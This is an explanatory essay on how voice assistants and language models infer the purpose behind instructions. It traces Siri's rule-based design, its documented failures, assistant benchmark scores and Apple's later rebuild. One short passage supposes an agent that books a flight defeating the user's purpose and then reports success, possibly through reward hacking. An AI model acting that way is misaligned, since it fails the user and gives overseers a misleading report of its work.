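# Whether AI systems can grasp the purpose behind an instruction, and why voice assistants such as Siri failed at simple questions

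## What an instruction says and what it is for

Following an instruction usually takes more than knowing what its words mean. People leave out most of what they want and nearly all of the reason for it, and expect the listener to infer the rest from the situation and general knowledge. Linguists and philosophers study how listeners do this, and computer scientists study how far machines can do the same.

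In a much-repeated example, a user tells Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's iPhone, "Call me an ambulance", and Siri promises to call the user "an ambulance" from then on. According to MIT Technology Review's *Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots' Stupidity* (2016), Siri once made this error, and Apple fixed it shortly after Siri's release in 2011. The article identifies neither the user nor the date of the exchange. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a version in which an unnamed cell phone chatbot makes the error and the new name is "Ann Ambulance". The evidence that early Siri did this is decent but secondhand.

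The mistake is easier to make than it looks, because "call me a taxi" and "call me a fool" have the same grammar. Only knowledge of taxis and fools shows that the first is a request for a vehicle and the second a request for an insult. Four terms help describe what went wrong. The *literal content* of an instruction is what its words mean on their own, and here they allow two readings. The *intent* is what the speaker wants done, which is for the phone to ring the emergency services. The *purpose* is the goal behind the requested action, which is to get a sick or injured person treated in time. A *hidden prerequisite* is an unstated condition that must hold for the action to achieve the purpose. For instance, an ambulance crew needs an address, which the caller has not mentioned.

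The assistant in the story misunderstood the words themselves, so it failed before the purpose of the request mattered. But choosing the right reading already takes some idea of what people are likely to want. MIT Technology Review told the story to introduce the Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest that used sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Grammatically, "they" could refer to either group, but readers choose the councilmen because they know why officials refuse permits. In 2016 the two best programs chose correctly 48 percent of the time, when random guessing would have scored 45 percent. Language models have long since surpassed that result, but the sentences still show that even the literal meaning of an utterance can depend on unstated knowledge.

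Suppose someone tells a phone at bedtime, "Wake me at six, I have a flight." The literal content is an order to wake the speaker at six and a report that the speaker has a flight. The speaker doesn't specify whether six means morning or evening, or say that the flight is the reason for waking. The intent is an alarm at six the next morning, and the purpose is to be on the plane. The hidden prerequisites include that the battery lasts the night, the alarm is loud enough, and six is early enough for the trip to the airport. If the plane leaves at half past six, an alarm at six carries out the intent, but the speaker still misses the flight.

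Intent and purpose can also diverge after the instruction is given. If the airline postpones the flight until the evening, the six o'clock alarm is still what the speaker asked for, but letting the speaker sleep would probably serve the purpose better. The speaker may also want the morning for packing, though, so a listener who cancels the alarm on a guess takes a risk that obeying would avoid.

### How listeners fill the gap

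The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people recover what a speaker leaves out. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) proposed that people in a conversation follow a cooperative principle and expect each other to follow it: contribute what the exchange requires at that point, given its accepted purpose. The course handout *Grice's System* lists the more specific maxims he placed under this principle. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to fall short of this, the listener assumes that the speaker is still trying to help and looks for a meaning that would make the remark helpful. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage around the corner.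 The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, which are hidden prerequisites of the driver's plan. But the answer would be useless if either were false, so the driver, assuming that the passer-by is trying to help, infers that both are true.

Grice called what a speaker conveys beyond what they say an *implicature*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists what a listener uses to infer one. In its example, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." To conclude that she is not going, Alan uses her words, his own question, the assumption that she is answering it, and the background knowledge that going to Paul's party is not work. If he had asked what she was going to do today, he would have learned from the same reply only that she was going to work. Barb can also cancel the implicature by adding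 that she might be able to leave early. People commonly make such inferences without effort or awareness, which is one reason they are surprised when a machine does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to Grice's theory, including that his principles predict implicatures that do not occur, that they often fail to single out one meaning, and that speakers frequently have goals other than cooperation. The second objection matters most for instructions. A listener who assumes the speaker is cooperative can infer that something is missing, but needs knowledge of alarms, airports and people to work out what it is.

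In an indirect request, a speaker asks for an action with a sentence whose literal meaning is different. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability. The Future of Life Institute (2017) describes an AI system that might stay still and respond "Yes", which answers the question truthfully but doesn't fulfil the request. A person at the table recognises the request because anyone can see that the neighbour is able to reach the salt, so a question about ability would be pointless. The same words could be a real question if a physiotherapist said them to a patient with an injured arm. Grice used the term "implicature" only for statements, which excludes questions and commands, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards them as similar in many important ways.

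A literal reading can fail even when a request is direct. The Future of Life Institute also describes a user who asks a computer for a word starting with the letter "a" and gets back "a". The reply meets every condition in the request, but users are unlikely to want it.

### Voice assistants, language models and agents

A *voice assistant*, such as Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is a program that answers or carries out spoken requests. Before language models, most voice assistants handled only a limited set of requests. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gave "skip to the next song" and "open the garage door" as typical commands when it described a research project on a more flexible assistant.

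Russell found three kinds of weakness in the assistants of 2019: access (they could not see what was going on around the user), content (they failed to grasp the meaning of what the user said) and context (they could not keep track of the goals, activities and relationships that make up daily life). Purpose belongs under context. He gives the example of a child in hospital with a broken arm. A useful assistant would have to know that a child in hospital is not also at home, that the stay will probably be short, and that the school needs to hear about the absence, none of which a parent would think to say. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), he said smart speakers were "okay" at turning a question into a search query but did not understand what the user was doing.

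A *language model* is a system that engineers first train to predict text and then train further to answer and follow instructions. In the first stage, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of writing. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual continuation a little more probable. The model can then continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer, because questions often come in lists. In the second stage, engineers train the model on examples of instructions with good replies, and on judgments about which of several replies is better. This training plausibly teaches the model a good deal about what people want from a request. It may also teach the model what a satisfying reply looks like, which is not quite the same as what people want.

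Researchers have long argued about how much understanding text prediction produces. In a conversation about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, published by Stanford HAI, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said that predicting words over a huge amount of text does not mean that a system is reading or understanding. He said GPT-3 could not understand even a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. Today's models are far more capable, so we can't assume his verdict applies to them, but his distinction between performing impressively and understanding the content is still relevant whenever someone treats a test score as a sign of understanding.

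*Agent* is an old and broad term in AI, and Russell calls the agent the field's central technical concept. In work on language models, it has a narrower sense: a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes out an action, such as opening a web page. Ordinary software performs the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next action. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or the process reaches a limit. If a chatbot misses the purpose of a request, the user can ignore its poor advice, but an agent may already have acted on the misunderstanding, for example by buying a ticket.

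### Three separate questions

Whether a machine "understands" what someone wants involves at least three questions: whether it can infer the purpose of a request, whether that inference decides its answer, and whether it acts to serve the purpose. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the next, as two invented cases show.

Suppose that a user writes to a language model: "My flight leaves at half past six. Should I set my alarm for six or for a quarter past?" The model recommends six, to allow a few extra minutes for getting dressed. If the user then asks what the alarm is for, the model replies, correctly, that the user has to get to the airport and board a plane. So the model can infer the purpose, and the inference had no effect on its advice. (Whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash is a question with the same kind of trap, since the car has to get there too.)

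In the other case, the agent gives good advice but then acts badly. A user has to be at a wedding in another city at noon and asks an agent how to get there. The agent recommends the early flight because every later one lands after the ceremony has begun. The user tells it to book. By then the early flight has sold out, so the agent buys a seat on the evening flight and reports that the booking is complete. It took the purpose of the trip into account when it gave advice but not when it booked the flight. One possible cause is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success in a way its designers did not want.

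Taking the right action does not prove that a system grasped the purpose of an instruction. Fortune (2016) relayed an Australian television report about Stacey Gleeson, who saw on a baby monitor that her one-year-old daughter had turned blue. Gleeson dropped her phone in panic and shouted to Siri to call an ambulance, and Siri did exactly what she needed. A year earlier, Groden (2015) had reported that the command "charge my phone 100%" also made Siri call the emergency services. Groden thought Siri was probably just responding to keywords, since "Phone 100" and "Phone 110" had the same effect and those are emergency numbers in India and China. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism lay behind Gleeson's call, but a rule that reacts to a few words would be enough to produce both results. In other cases, designers infer the user's purpose in advance. Many phones sound the alarm even when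 the user has silenced the ringer because a designer foresaw what a sleeper would want, and the phone itself infers nothing.

Each question therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test whether a system can infer a purpose by asking it what the speaker wanted, or what else has to be true for the plan to work, as tests of implied meaning do. A good score shows that the system can work out what was left unsaid when a question points to it, which is easier than noticing the omission unprompted.

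To find out whether the inference about purpose decides the answer, the researcher has to ask for advice without stating the purpose. Pairs of requests work best. One request might propose a six o'clock alarm before a flight at half past six, and the other the same alarm before a flight at noon. A system that warns against both alarms is merely cautious, and one that accepts both is not taking the flight time into account. If it warns against only the alarm before the early flight, and does so reliably over many such pairs, there is good reason to think that the purpose affects its answers.

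To judge whether a system acts to serve an instruction's purpose, researchers have to look at what it did. The record of an agent's steps shows which actions it took and in what order, and the outcome shows whether the user has a ticket for a flight that lands before noon. The agent's report is weak evidence, since the agent that booked the evening flight also reported success.

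## How the original Siri turned speech into actions

Researchers mostly have to use a language model's behaviour to judge what it has inferred. The original Siri is easier to examine because its inventors described the design behind it in a patent and several papers. These largely explain why Siri could make an appointment and then fail to answer a simple question about the same calendar.

Siri came out of SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. Cheyer and Gruber (2010), in *Siri*, traced it to SRI's CALO project (the "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes"), which involved 25 research organisations over five years and received $150 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adam Cheyer was CALO's chief architect. According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), the idea for a company took shape after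 Dag Kittlaus joined in mid-2007 and built a working demonstration that convinced SRI's commercialisation board. Tom Gruber, a specialist in user experience, became the third founder. They released Siri in February 2010, and Apple bought the company within months. In October 2011, the assistant became the main selling point of the iPhone 4S.

The founders intended Siri to help with errands. In *Siri*, a keynote from the year before the release, Gruber (2009) described a "task focused" assistant that could help with things such as booking a restaurant, getting tickets to a show and inviting a friend.

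### Active ontologies

In computing, an *ontology* is a structured description of the kinds of things in a subject, their attributes and the relations among them. An ontology of meetings would record that a meeting has a time, a place, a topic and attendees. Normally an ontology is only data, and a separate program reasons over it. Cheyer and Didier Guzzoni, a researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, merged the data and the program in their invention, the *active ontology*, which is a running program laid out in the shape of an ontology. Each of its processing elements, which the inventors call concepts, stands for one thing in the domain and also does the computing related to it. *Method and apparatus for building an intelligent automated assistant*, an Apple patent that goes back to a provisional application of September 2005, describes the invention.

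A concept contains rules, each pairing a condition with an action. When an incoming fact matches a rule's condition, the action runs, and the concept can pass its result to connected concepts. The inventors give the example of a system that reminds someone to take medicine after breakfast. Sensors around the home report facts such as "the user is in the kitchen". One concept confirms the location and passes it to another, which determines whether the user is getting food. The system uses a clock for timing. The user should sit at the table for about twenty-five minutes and take the medicine about thirty minutes after finishing. If the system has not detected the user taking it by then, one of the concepts produces a reminder.

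Language works the same way, with words in place of sensor readings. *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies* (Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer, 2007) describes an assistant that arranges meetings for people who write to it in plain English. The developer first draws a tree of what a valid command contains, which for a meeting is a set of persons, a topic, a location and a date. The developer then lists words and patterns that identify each concept.

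The leaves of the tree are sensor concepts. Each one scans the incoming words for one kind of thing and rates whatever it finds. The topic sensor treats any word that follows "about" as a candidate for the topic. The date sensor has more elaborate rules, which turn phrases such as "tomorrow morning" into a day, month, year, hour and minute. A gathering node, such as the one for meetings, assembles the findings of its sensors into a structured command and rates the result. A selection node passes on the best-rated of several candidates. If the assistant could also organise trips, a node at the top of the tree would choose between a meeting and a trip.

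That last choice is of a *command type*, one of a fixed list of requests the assistant can handle. A command's *slots* are the blanks it needs filled, such as the date. *Using Event Alert Text as Input to an Automated Assistant* (Gruber, Cheyer and Guzzoni, 2015) uses the terms domain, task and parameters for much the same structure.

Suppose the organiser writes "organize a meeting with john doe and mary smith tomorrow at 2 pm about funding". The sensors find two people, a date and a topic but no location. If the developer has marked the location as mandatory, the assistant asks for one. The organiser can answer in fragments, because the nodes keep their values between messages. "Tomorrow at 7 am" changes the time, and "with bob" adds an attendee. When the organiser writes "do it", a second active ontology carries out a fixed plan. It searches the attendees' online calendars for hours when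 everyone is free and emails them to propose the first. If anyone refuses, it proposes the next hour, and once everyone has accepted, it enters the meeting in all the calendars. A third active ontology picks the outside services for these steps. Calendar and email services register what they can do, so the plan only needs to specify the type of service.

This process doesn't analyse the sentence as a whole. Guzzoni and colleagues also offered developers a parser based on grammar, but they recommended spotting words and patterns, which they said was natural for developers and gave good results. As a result, given "a meeting of about an hour", the topic rule would propose "an" as the topic.

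### What Apple has published

It is hard to establish how much of this survived in the product. Apple's later patents keep the idea. *Better Resolution When Referencing to Concepts* (Giuli and Treadgold, 2015) still uses an active ontology to process the user's words. *Task flow identification based on user intent* (Gruber, Cheyer and colleagues, 2025), the latest in a chain of continuation applications, was granted in September 2025. But a patent only sets out what its owner claims as an invention. It doesn't show that the owner's product works that way, so the 2025 patent is no evidence that Siri still ran on the old design that year.

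Apple's researchers wrote little else about how Siri interpreted requests. *Spoken Language Understanding for Natural Interaction* (Bellegarda, 2013) was a conference talk on the two main frameworks for interpreting what users say to an assistant, but the proceedings contain only a one-paragraph abstract, with no details of Siri. Apple published more about speech. Its Machine Learning Journal explained how an iPhone detects the phrase "Hey Siri" and avoids responding to other people's voices (Moren, *Apple is serious about machine learning, but maybe the wrong parts*). Between 2011 and 2025, Apple does not appear to have published a comparable account of how the production system understood language, or the rules for even one command. Any step-by-step account of how Siri handled a particular request is therefore partly a reconstruction.

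### "Set an alarm for six"

To handle this request, the inventors' mechanism would first use speech recognition software to turn the sound into text, then pass the words to the sensor concepts. A sensor for times, built like the date sensor in the meeting assistant, recognises "six", and another sensor recognises "alarm". A gathering node for the alarm command combines the two and rates the result highly because the command accounts for nearly every word. A node for calendar entries may also have picked up "six", but its rating is lower because nothing else supports it. The selection node therefore selects the alarm. The only mandatory slot, the time, already has a value, so the assistant doesn't need to ask the user for anything. It sends the command to the phone's clock, which sets the alarm.

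The sensors, ratings, gathering and selection nodes, mandatory slots and calls to services are documented for the research system. The alarm node, its vocabulary and its ratings are guesses about the product. The trace also leaves out how Siri chose between six in the morning and six in the evening. A designer could have had Siri pick whichever came next or ask the user. Either method would usually set the right alarm without requiring the phone to represent why anyone wants to wake up.

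### Kieran Healy's calendar

In *Siri in Practice*, written soon after the iPhone 4S came out in October 2011, the sociologist Kieran Healy described a morning of using the assistant. He asked it about events already in his calendar, including one his wife had entered in their shared calendar.

| Calendar entry | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duke flu clinic, Student Union (walk-in) | When is my flu clinic appointment? | Correct answer |
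| Kieran volunteers at school | When do I volunteer at school? | Web search |
| Kieran volunteers at school | When does Kieran volunteer at school? | 11 schools nearby |
| Kieran volunteers at school | When is "Kieran volunteers at school"? | Correct answer |
| Travel to Boston | When do I travel to Boston? | Web search |
| Travel to Boston | When do I go to Boston? | Map of Boston |
| Travel to Boston | When is "Travel to Boston"? | Web search |
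| Travel to Boston | When is my Travel to Boston? | Correct answer |
| Talk at Tufts | When do I talk at Tufts? | Failure |
| Talk at Tufts | When is my talk at Tufts? | Correct answer |

One user recorded the questions and results on a single morning, but what happened inside Siri is not documented. The most useful guide is a related patent, *Method and apparatus for searching using an active ontology*, which describes a program where each word of a search activates the nodes that match it. The program then tries to account for as many words as possible and adopts the interpretation with the best weight.

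That would explain why Siri answered "When does Kieran volunteer at school?" with a list of schools. The word "school" would match a kind of place in Siri's command for finding local businesses and services, and the missing location could default to wherever the phone was. This reading ignores most of the question, including "when", but Siri could still choose it if no other command accounted for more of the question. The calendar command evidently didn't, even though the question differs from the event's title by little more than the "s" in "volunteers".

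"When do I volunteer at school?" also contains the word "school", yet it led to a web search. Healy thought Siri had mistaken his similar question about Boston for a request for advice, such as when to plant tomatoes. The opening "When do I" may have had the same effect here. But that doesn't explain why quoting the event's title worked for the school and failed for Boston, and neither does anything in the published design.

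Healy still found Siri "basically very impressive", but wondered how long users would put up with wording both their events and their questions to suit it. The inventors had wanted to spare users this effort. *Maintaining context information between user interactions with a voice assistant*, from the same family of Siri patents, says that users will not have to learn which functions exist.

### Why easy questions were hard

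Siri cannot act on a request that fits none of the command types. *Active input elicitation by intelligent automated assistant* (Bastea-Forte, Brigham and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that matches the user's words to candidates from a set of predefined domains, so it can only choose among interpretations that a developer has supplied. Apple's guidance for app developers also defines a domain as a category of tasks that "Siri knows how to talk about", such as messaging, calling and workouts. Developers can add their own commands, but they have to add each one individually. After leaving Apple to found Viv Labs, Siri's creators complained that Siri could only do what it had been explicitly programmed to do, according to 9to5Mac's *Former Siri team working on radically new virtual personal assistant*.

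This is why Siri's failures looked so strange. People find a question easy when answering it takes little thought, whereas this design finds it easy when a developer foresaw it. There is little reason for the two to coincide. (Siri failed at "What month is it?" as late as 2025, although nobody outside Apple has shown that a missing command was the cause.)

To answer Healy's question about volunteering, Siri also had to connect the fact that the speaker was Kieran with an entry about Kieran volunteering. Both facts are simple, and the phone may well have held them, since Siri could already work out whom a user meant by "my wife". But an active ontology has no general way to infer a third fact from two others. It can do so only where a developer has written a rule for that combination, as Guzzoni and colleagues did when their assistant compared several people's calendars to find a free hour.

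Apple's engineers later tried to make such combinations easier. Giuli and Treadgold's application identifies a main command, then treats parts of the sentence as smaller requests to resolve first. If a user asked for directions to their next appointment, the assistant could look up the appointment and use its address as the destination. This would cover many useful requests, but only when every part matches a concept that somebody has modelled.

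Pixel Envy's *The Information*, a 2023 blog post, gives a later example of Siri failing to connect related facts. The writer was cooking when his wife texted him, and he told Siri to reply to her. Siri asked which of her phone numbers to use, although she had just sent a message from one of them. He adds that the request used to work, so the old design may not be the cause. But the error is one you would expect from a program that treats a slot as empty when the words of the request don't fill it.

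The design has no place for the purpose of a request. The meeting command has slots for people, topic, location and date, but none for what the organiser hopes to achieve. If someone tells such an assistant "Wake me at six, I have a flight", "six" fills a slot, while "flight" either goes unused or counts as evidence for another command, such as checking a flight's status. A developer could add a slot for the reason, but it would make no difference without further rules about how early people should get up for flights, job interviews and everything else.

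The designers did think about purposes. In the patent's example of a film search, the developer can require the user to supply a geographical area. Film listings are of little use to someone who wants to go to the cinema unless the cinemas are within reach. A mandatory slot like this is a hidden prerequisite that a developer noticed in advance and built in. The timing of the medicine reminder likewise reflects what somebody knew about the medicine. If a doctor told the patient to stop taking it, the reminders would continue until someone changed the rules.

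Guzzoni and colleagues hoped that a future assistant could watch what a user was doing, work out the user's goal and offer help unasked. The system they had built did not do this, and they listed it as future work in 2007.

Web search made these gaps harder to see. When Siri had no command for a question, it could send the question to a search engine and show the results, which often helped with questions about the world. The Ringer (2016) recalled that a surprising number of early queries ended in Google results, and that Siri answered accurately only about two-thirds of the time even when it had heard the question correctly. But no website could have told Healy when he was due at the school. The search results also did not show whether Siri had misheard him, lacked a command for the question, or looked in the calendar and found nothing. Telling him that Siri could not answer questions of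 that form would have been more useful, though less impressive in a product that Apple had advertised as a conversational assistant.

### What the design did well

The approach had advantages for the errands it covered. Guzzoni's doctoral thesis, *Active* (2008), compared a mobile assistant built this way with Google Mobile, then the leading search application for phones. Users attempted ten travel-related tasks with each and did significantly better with the assistant, in both effectiveness and time taken. Guzzoni was testing his own system in a domain he had built it for, so the result doesn't show how well the approach handles questions outside that domain. Within it, a program that encodes what a flight search needs, such as a destination and a date, can plausibly beat a list of links.

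Matching words against patterns takes very little computing power compared with running a language model, and prototypes were quick to build. After a short tutorial, software developers in Guzzoni's study programmed the core of the mobile assistant in less than two hours. The meeting assistant took three working days to design, build and test.

A developer could also predict what such a system would do and trace an error to a particular rule. The system could take only the actions someone had programmed, and it could ask for a missing detail before acting. The worst result in Healy's tests was an unwanted list of schools. Still, even a short list of commands can include one that does harm when carried out at the wrong moment, such as the emergency call a phone reportedly made when its owner said "charge my phone 100%".

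Healy's table shows that Siri was harder for users to predict than for its developers. In June 2012, after hearing plenty of complaints, Kittlaus defended the product to an audience in Chicago. According to Fortune (2012), he said a company would not launch such a product unless it was in "the 90th percentile of working if you're using it properly". That may have been true, but the users Fortune described were complaining about slow responses and poor speech recognition, which proper use would not have fixed. Using Siri properly also meant knowing which requests its developers had anticipated.

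### John Burkey's account

Apple could in principle have kept adding missing commands to Siri, but John Burkey, a former Apple engineer who was assigned to improve Siri in 2014, told the New York Times in 2023 that this was very slow. In the passage quoted by Pixel Envy, he describes a database with a gigantic list of words in nearly two dozen languages, including the names of musicians and restaurants. He called it "one big snowball" because any new word went "in one big pile". MacRumors' *Apple Engineers Reportedly Working on ChatGPT-Like AI Despite Siri Design Flaws* (2023) reports his claim that even adding new phrases meant rebuilding the whole database, which could take up to six weeks, and that larger features, such as new search tools, could take up to a year.

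By contrast, Guzzoni and colleagues wrote that a developer could add a phone number to the research system's description of a person with a few steps in a graphical editor, without editing code or shutting anything down. Both accounts could be accurate, because a prototype for meetings has a handful of sensors, while a product for millions of people has to recognise every singer and restaurant they might mention. Each added name can also match words in unrelated requests, as "school" apparently did in Healy's question, so engineers have more to check every time the vocabulary grows. This explanation is a guess, and it is unclear from Burkey's remarks about a database how much of the active ontology was still in use by 2014.

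Pixel Envy points out that the claim about the database rests on Burkey alone. He had already told a similar story around the time of Apple's 2018 developer conference, in VICE News' *Apple protects your privacy, and Siri sucks because of it*. There he compared Siri's engineers to priests in an old science-fiction plot who inherit a machine they no longer understand and chant at it in the hope that it will work. This supports the impression that the system had become hard to change, but it also comes from Burkey, who worked on Siri's advanced development team only from 2014 to 2016.

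Other explanations put less weight on Siri's design. VICE News blamed Apple's reluctance to collect data about its users. MacRumors' *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts* (2023) summarises reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that described turf battles among senior leaders and arguments over the assistant's direction. Siri's leaders reportedly would not invest in tools for analysing how people used it, and engineers could not even find out how many people used it. This lack of data would have been especially damaging because Siri depended on developers to anticipate requests, and the questions that ended in a web search were the best available guide to which commands were missing.

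These explanations are compatible, and all of them may be true of Apple. 9to5Mac reports that the company rebuilt Siri "from the ground up" for iOS 27, its 2026 phone software, which suggests that the underlying system was part of the problem. But language models had improved for years by then, which would have been a reason to replace even a well-maintained system of rules.

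## Voice assistants in use, before and after language models

Kieran Healy asked Siri ten questions one morning in 2011. Loup Ventures, an investment firm that wrote about the technologies it backed, asked several assistants 800 questions each and repeated the test as the products changed. Its 2018 and 2019 tests show roughly how often the older assistants answered correctly, and how much a score depends on what the testers count as understanding.

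### Eight hundred questions

Loup Ventures' *Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test* describes a quiz the firm gave four smartphone assistants in 2018. The questions covered local businesses ("Where is the nearest coffee shop?"), shopping, navigation, general information ("Who do the Twins play tonight?") and commands ("Remind me to call Steve at 2pm today"). For each reply, the testers graded separately whether the assistant understood the user and whether its response was correct. The firm gave smart speakers a similar quiz that December (Loup Ventures, *Annual Smart Speaker IQ Test*) and tested smartphone assistants again in 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the 2019 scores from ETCentric's *Google Assistant Wins Top Spot in Loup Ventures IQ Test* (2019).

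| Assistant | Smartphones, 2018 | Smart speakers, 2018 | Smartphones, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 86 | 88 | 93 |
| Siri (Apple) | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 61 | 73 | 80 |
| Cortana (Microsoft) | 52 | 63 | not tested |

Every assistant came close to perfect on the first grade, which was for understanding the question. In the 2018 phone test, Siri misunderstood only 11 of the 800 questions but answered about 170 incorrectly, so the testers judged that it had understood about 160 of the questions it got wrong. The grade probably measured little more than whether the assistant had recognized the words. Nearly every misunderstood question contained a proper noun, often the name of a local town or restaurant. In the smart speaker quiz, the firm described the same grade as understanding what the user *said*.

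Testers in the smart speaker quiz asked, "How much would a manicure cost?" Alexa offered them a manicure kit for $59 on Amazon, while Google Assistant said that a basic manicure costs about $20. Alexa had evidently recognized the word "manicure", and its reply included a price, but people who ask this usually want to know what a salon charges. Working that out takes some knowledge of manicures.

The scores are less useful for tracking progress, because Loup Ventures changed its questions between rounds. Siri's score on Apple's HomePod speaker rose by 22 percentage points in nine months, which the firm attributed to Apple enabling more domains. Such a gain would be expected in a system that could only carry out command types its developers had supplied. Perficient's *Digital Personal Assistants Study* (2019) used 4,999 queries and found that Siri's accuracy had dropped by about 12 percent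 since the previous year, while Loup Ventures had found it improving. The two results could both be right, because Perficient asked only for information, while Loup Ventures also tested commands, which were Siri's best category.

Loup Ventures also recognised that a correct answer may not be very useful. It suggested that when a user asks what is on the calendar, a useful reply might give the time and place of the next meeting, say how long the journey takes by car or bus, and bring up directions. A list of the day's events would answer the question, but the longer reply would also help the user get to the meeting, which is probably why they asked.

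### A challenge for a ten-year-old

In December 2021, Kristin Livdahl, a mother in the United States, wrote on Twitter that her ten-year-old daughter had asked Alexa for a challenge. Alexa replied with one it had found on the web, which was to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger half plugged into a wall socket. This can cause an electric shock or a fire. Livdahl was in the room and intervened, and nobody was hurt. Amazon told the BBC that it had fixed the error once it became aware of it.

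The reply matched the literal request, since the stunt was a challenge and people on the internet called it one, but it was useless for the purpose. According to Livdahl, the weather was bad, and she and her daughter had been doing exercises set by a physical education teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over while balancing a shoe on one foot. Her daughter wanted another of those. Alexa had no information about the exercises, but it didn't need any to rule out the stunt. Anyone who asks a voice assistant for a challenge wants one they can try without being electrocuted, which is so obvious that no one would think to say it.

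When Alexa received a request its designers had not anticipated, it could read out text from a web page. Siri searched the web for such requests too, but usually left the user to choose from a list of links. A person reading that list can tell a game from a warning about a dangerous craze. When an assistant reads out a single result as its answer, nobody makes that check before the user hears it. Amazon could block this stunt, but that would not enable Alexa to recognise other dangerous stunts.

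### Super Bowls and months

By January 2025, Apple had added AI features called Apple Intelligence to its newer iPhones, and Siri could pass some questions to ChatGPT. *Not So Super, Apple* (2025), a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, describes asking an iPhone that month who had won each Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, from the first to the sixtieth. Only 58 had taken place. According to the post, Siri named the right winner for 20 of them, or 34 percent, "with the absolute most charitable interpretation". The 20 include the tenth game, for which Siri described the ninth, which had the same winner.

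Siri also credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 Super Bowls they had not won. When asked about the thirteenth Super Bowl, it showed the Eagles with the label "Super Bowl 52 Winner". The label suggests that Siri matched the words "Super Bowl" and ignored the number, though Apple has not explained the error. A sample of the same questions produced identical mistakes on a Mac with the older Siri, so Apple Intelligence apparently made no difference. For the sixteenth game, Siri offered to ask ChatGPT, which answered correctly.

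The designer Louie Mantia (2025), in *Siri Will Never Win the Super Bowl*, objected that hardly anyone uses Siri this way except to test its limits. He argued that there is always more trivia to ask for, so if Siri learned every winner, critics would then ask about the most valuable players. He mostly asks his HomePods to play music, find his phone and tell him the weather.

He is right about what the score means. The blogger started counting only after getting a string of wrong answers, so 34 percent describes Siri's performance on a topic already known to give it trouble. Comparing that score with the 83 percent from 2019 can't show that Siri had declined. Apple's response also supports him. A week and a half after the post, One Foot Tsunami's *The Universe Answered* (2025) reported that Siri now had the right winner for the thirteenth Super Bowl, apparently because of an emergency fix.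 A correction made under publicity is weak evidence of how Siri handles questions that nobody has publicised.

The claim about what people want from an assistant is weaker. In a January 2017 press release, Apple had promoted Siri as a source of Super Bowl trivia, and Loup Ventures called simple requests for information one of the most common uses of voice computing, though without giving figures. People's habits also depend on what has worked for them before, so what they ask of an unreliable assistant is a poor guide to what they would ask of a good one. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, lists reminders, timers, music and messages as his usual requests, much like Mantia's, but adds that he had learned from Siri's shortcomings not to rely on it for anything else.

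Mantia's best point is that Siri should not have guessed. A user who wants to know who won is better off with a page of search results than with the wrong team. He considered another failure more damning than the Super Bowl one. When he asked his HomePod for his MacBook's battery percentage, which Apple's Find My app displays, Siri could not answer. He proposed that Siri should be able to do whatever a user can do in Apple's own apps.

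By that standard, Siri's failure in March 2025 was inexcusable. A Reddit user asked Siri what month it was, and Siri replied that it did not understand. Android Authority's *Siri is melting down over being asked what month it is* (2025) repeated the question and got the same result. Google Assistant gave the date, and Google's newer assistant, Gemini, answered "March". The question has no hidden purpose that Siri could have missed, and every iPhone keeps track of the date. The repeated test shows that the failure affected more than one phone, but not how many it affected or what caused it.

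Readers of MacRumors' *Siri Still Struggles to Answer Very Basic Questions* responded with their own examples. One had asked Siri, "Does Greece have any Apple stores?" Siri found a shop on West 14th Street in New York and asked whether that was the one. The reply resembles the list of schools that Healy received in 2011 and may have had the same cause.

### Rebuilding Siri

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple previewed a Siri that could draw on a user's messages and emails and act inside apps. In March 2025 it postponed these features, reportedly because they did not work reliably enough. They took nearly two years to arrive, according to TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026). In May 2026 Apple sought approval for a $250 million settlement with people who had bought iPhones in the meantime.

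Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in interviews in June 2025 that Apple had developed two architectures for the new Siri. The first worked well enough to demonstrate in 2024, but months of further work did not bring it up to the quality customers expected, so Apple moved to the second. Bloomberg reported that August that Federighi had told staff the first architecture was a hybrid, in which one system handled existing commands such as timers and another, based on language models, handled everything else.

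A hybrid could cause trouble when a request needs both systems. Suppose a user asks for an alarm an hour before the first meeting of the day. The old system handles alarms, but working out the time means finding the meeting and subtracting an hour, so one system would have to pass its result to the other. Federighi's account doesn't establish that Apple's failures were of this kind. He was also the executive responsible for the software, so he had good reason to present the delay as a matter of high standards.

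In January 2026, Apple announced an agreement with Google to use its Gemini models. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) says that the Gemini models helped train the models behind the new assistant, which Apple (2026) introduced as "Siri AI" on 8 June. Some of the assistant's language models run on the device and others on Apple's servers. A component called the system orchestrator connects them to the phone's search index, which covers messages, emails and other content, and to a collection of actions that apps can perform. Apple's announcement does not explain how the orchestrator chooses among these. The collection suggests that developers still have to supply the actions, but no longer have to foresee how a user will ask for them.

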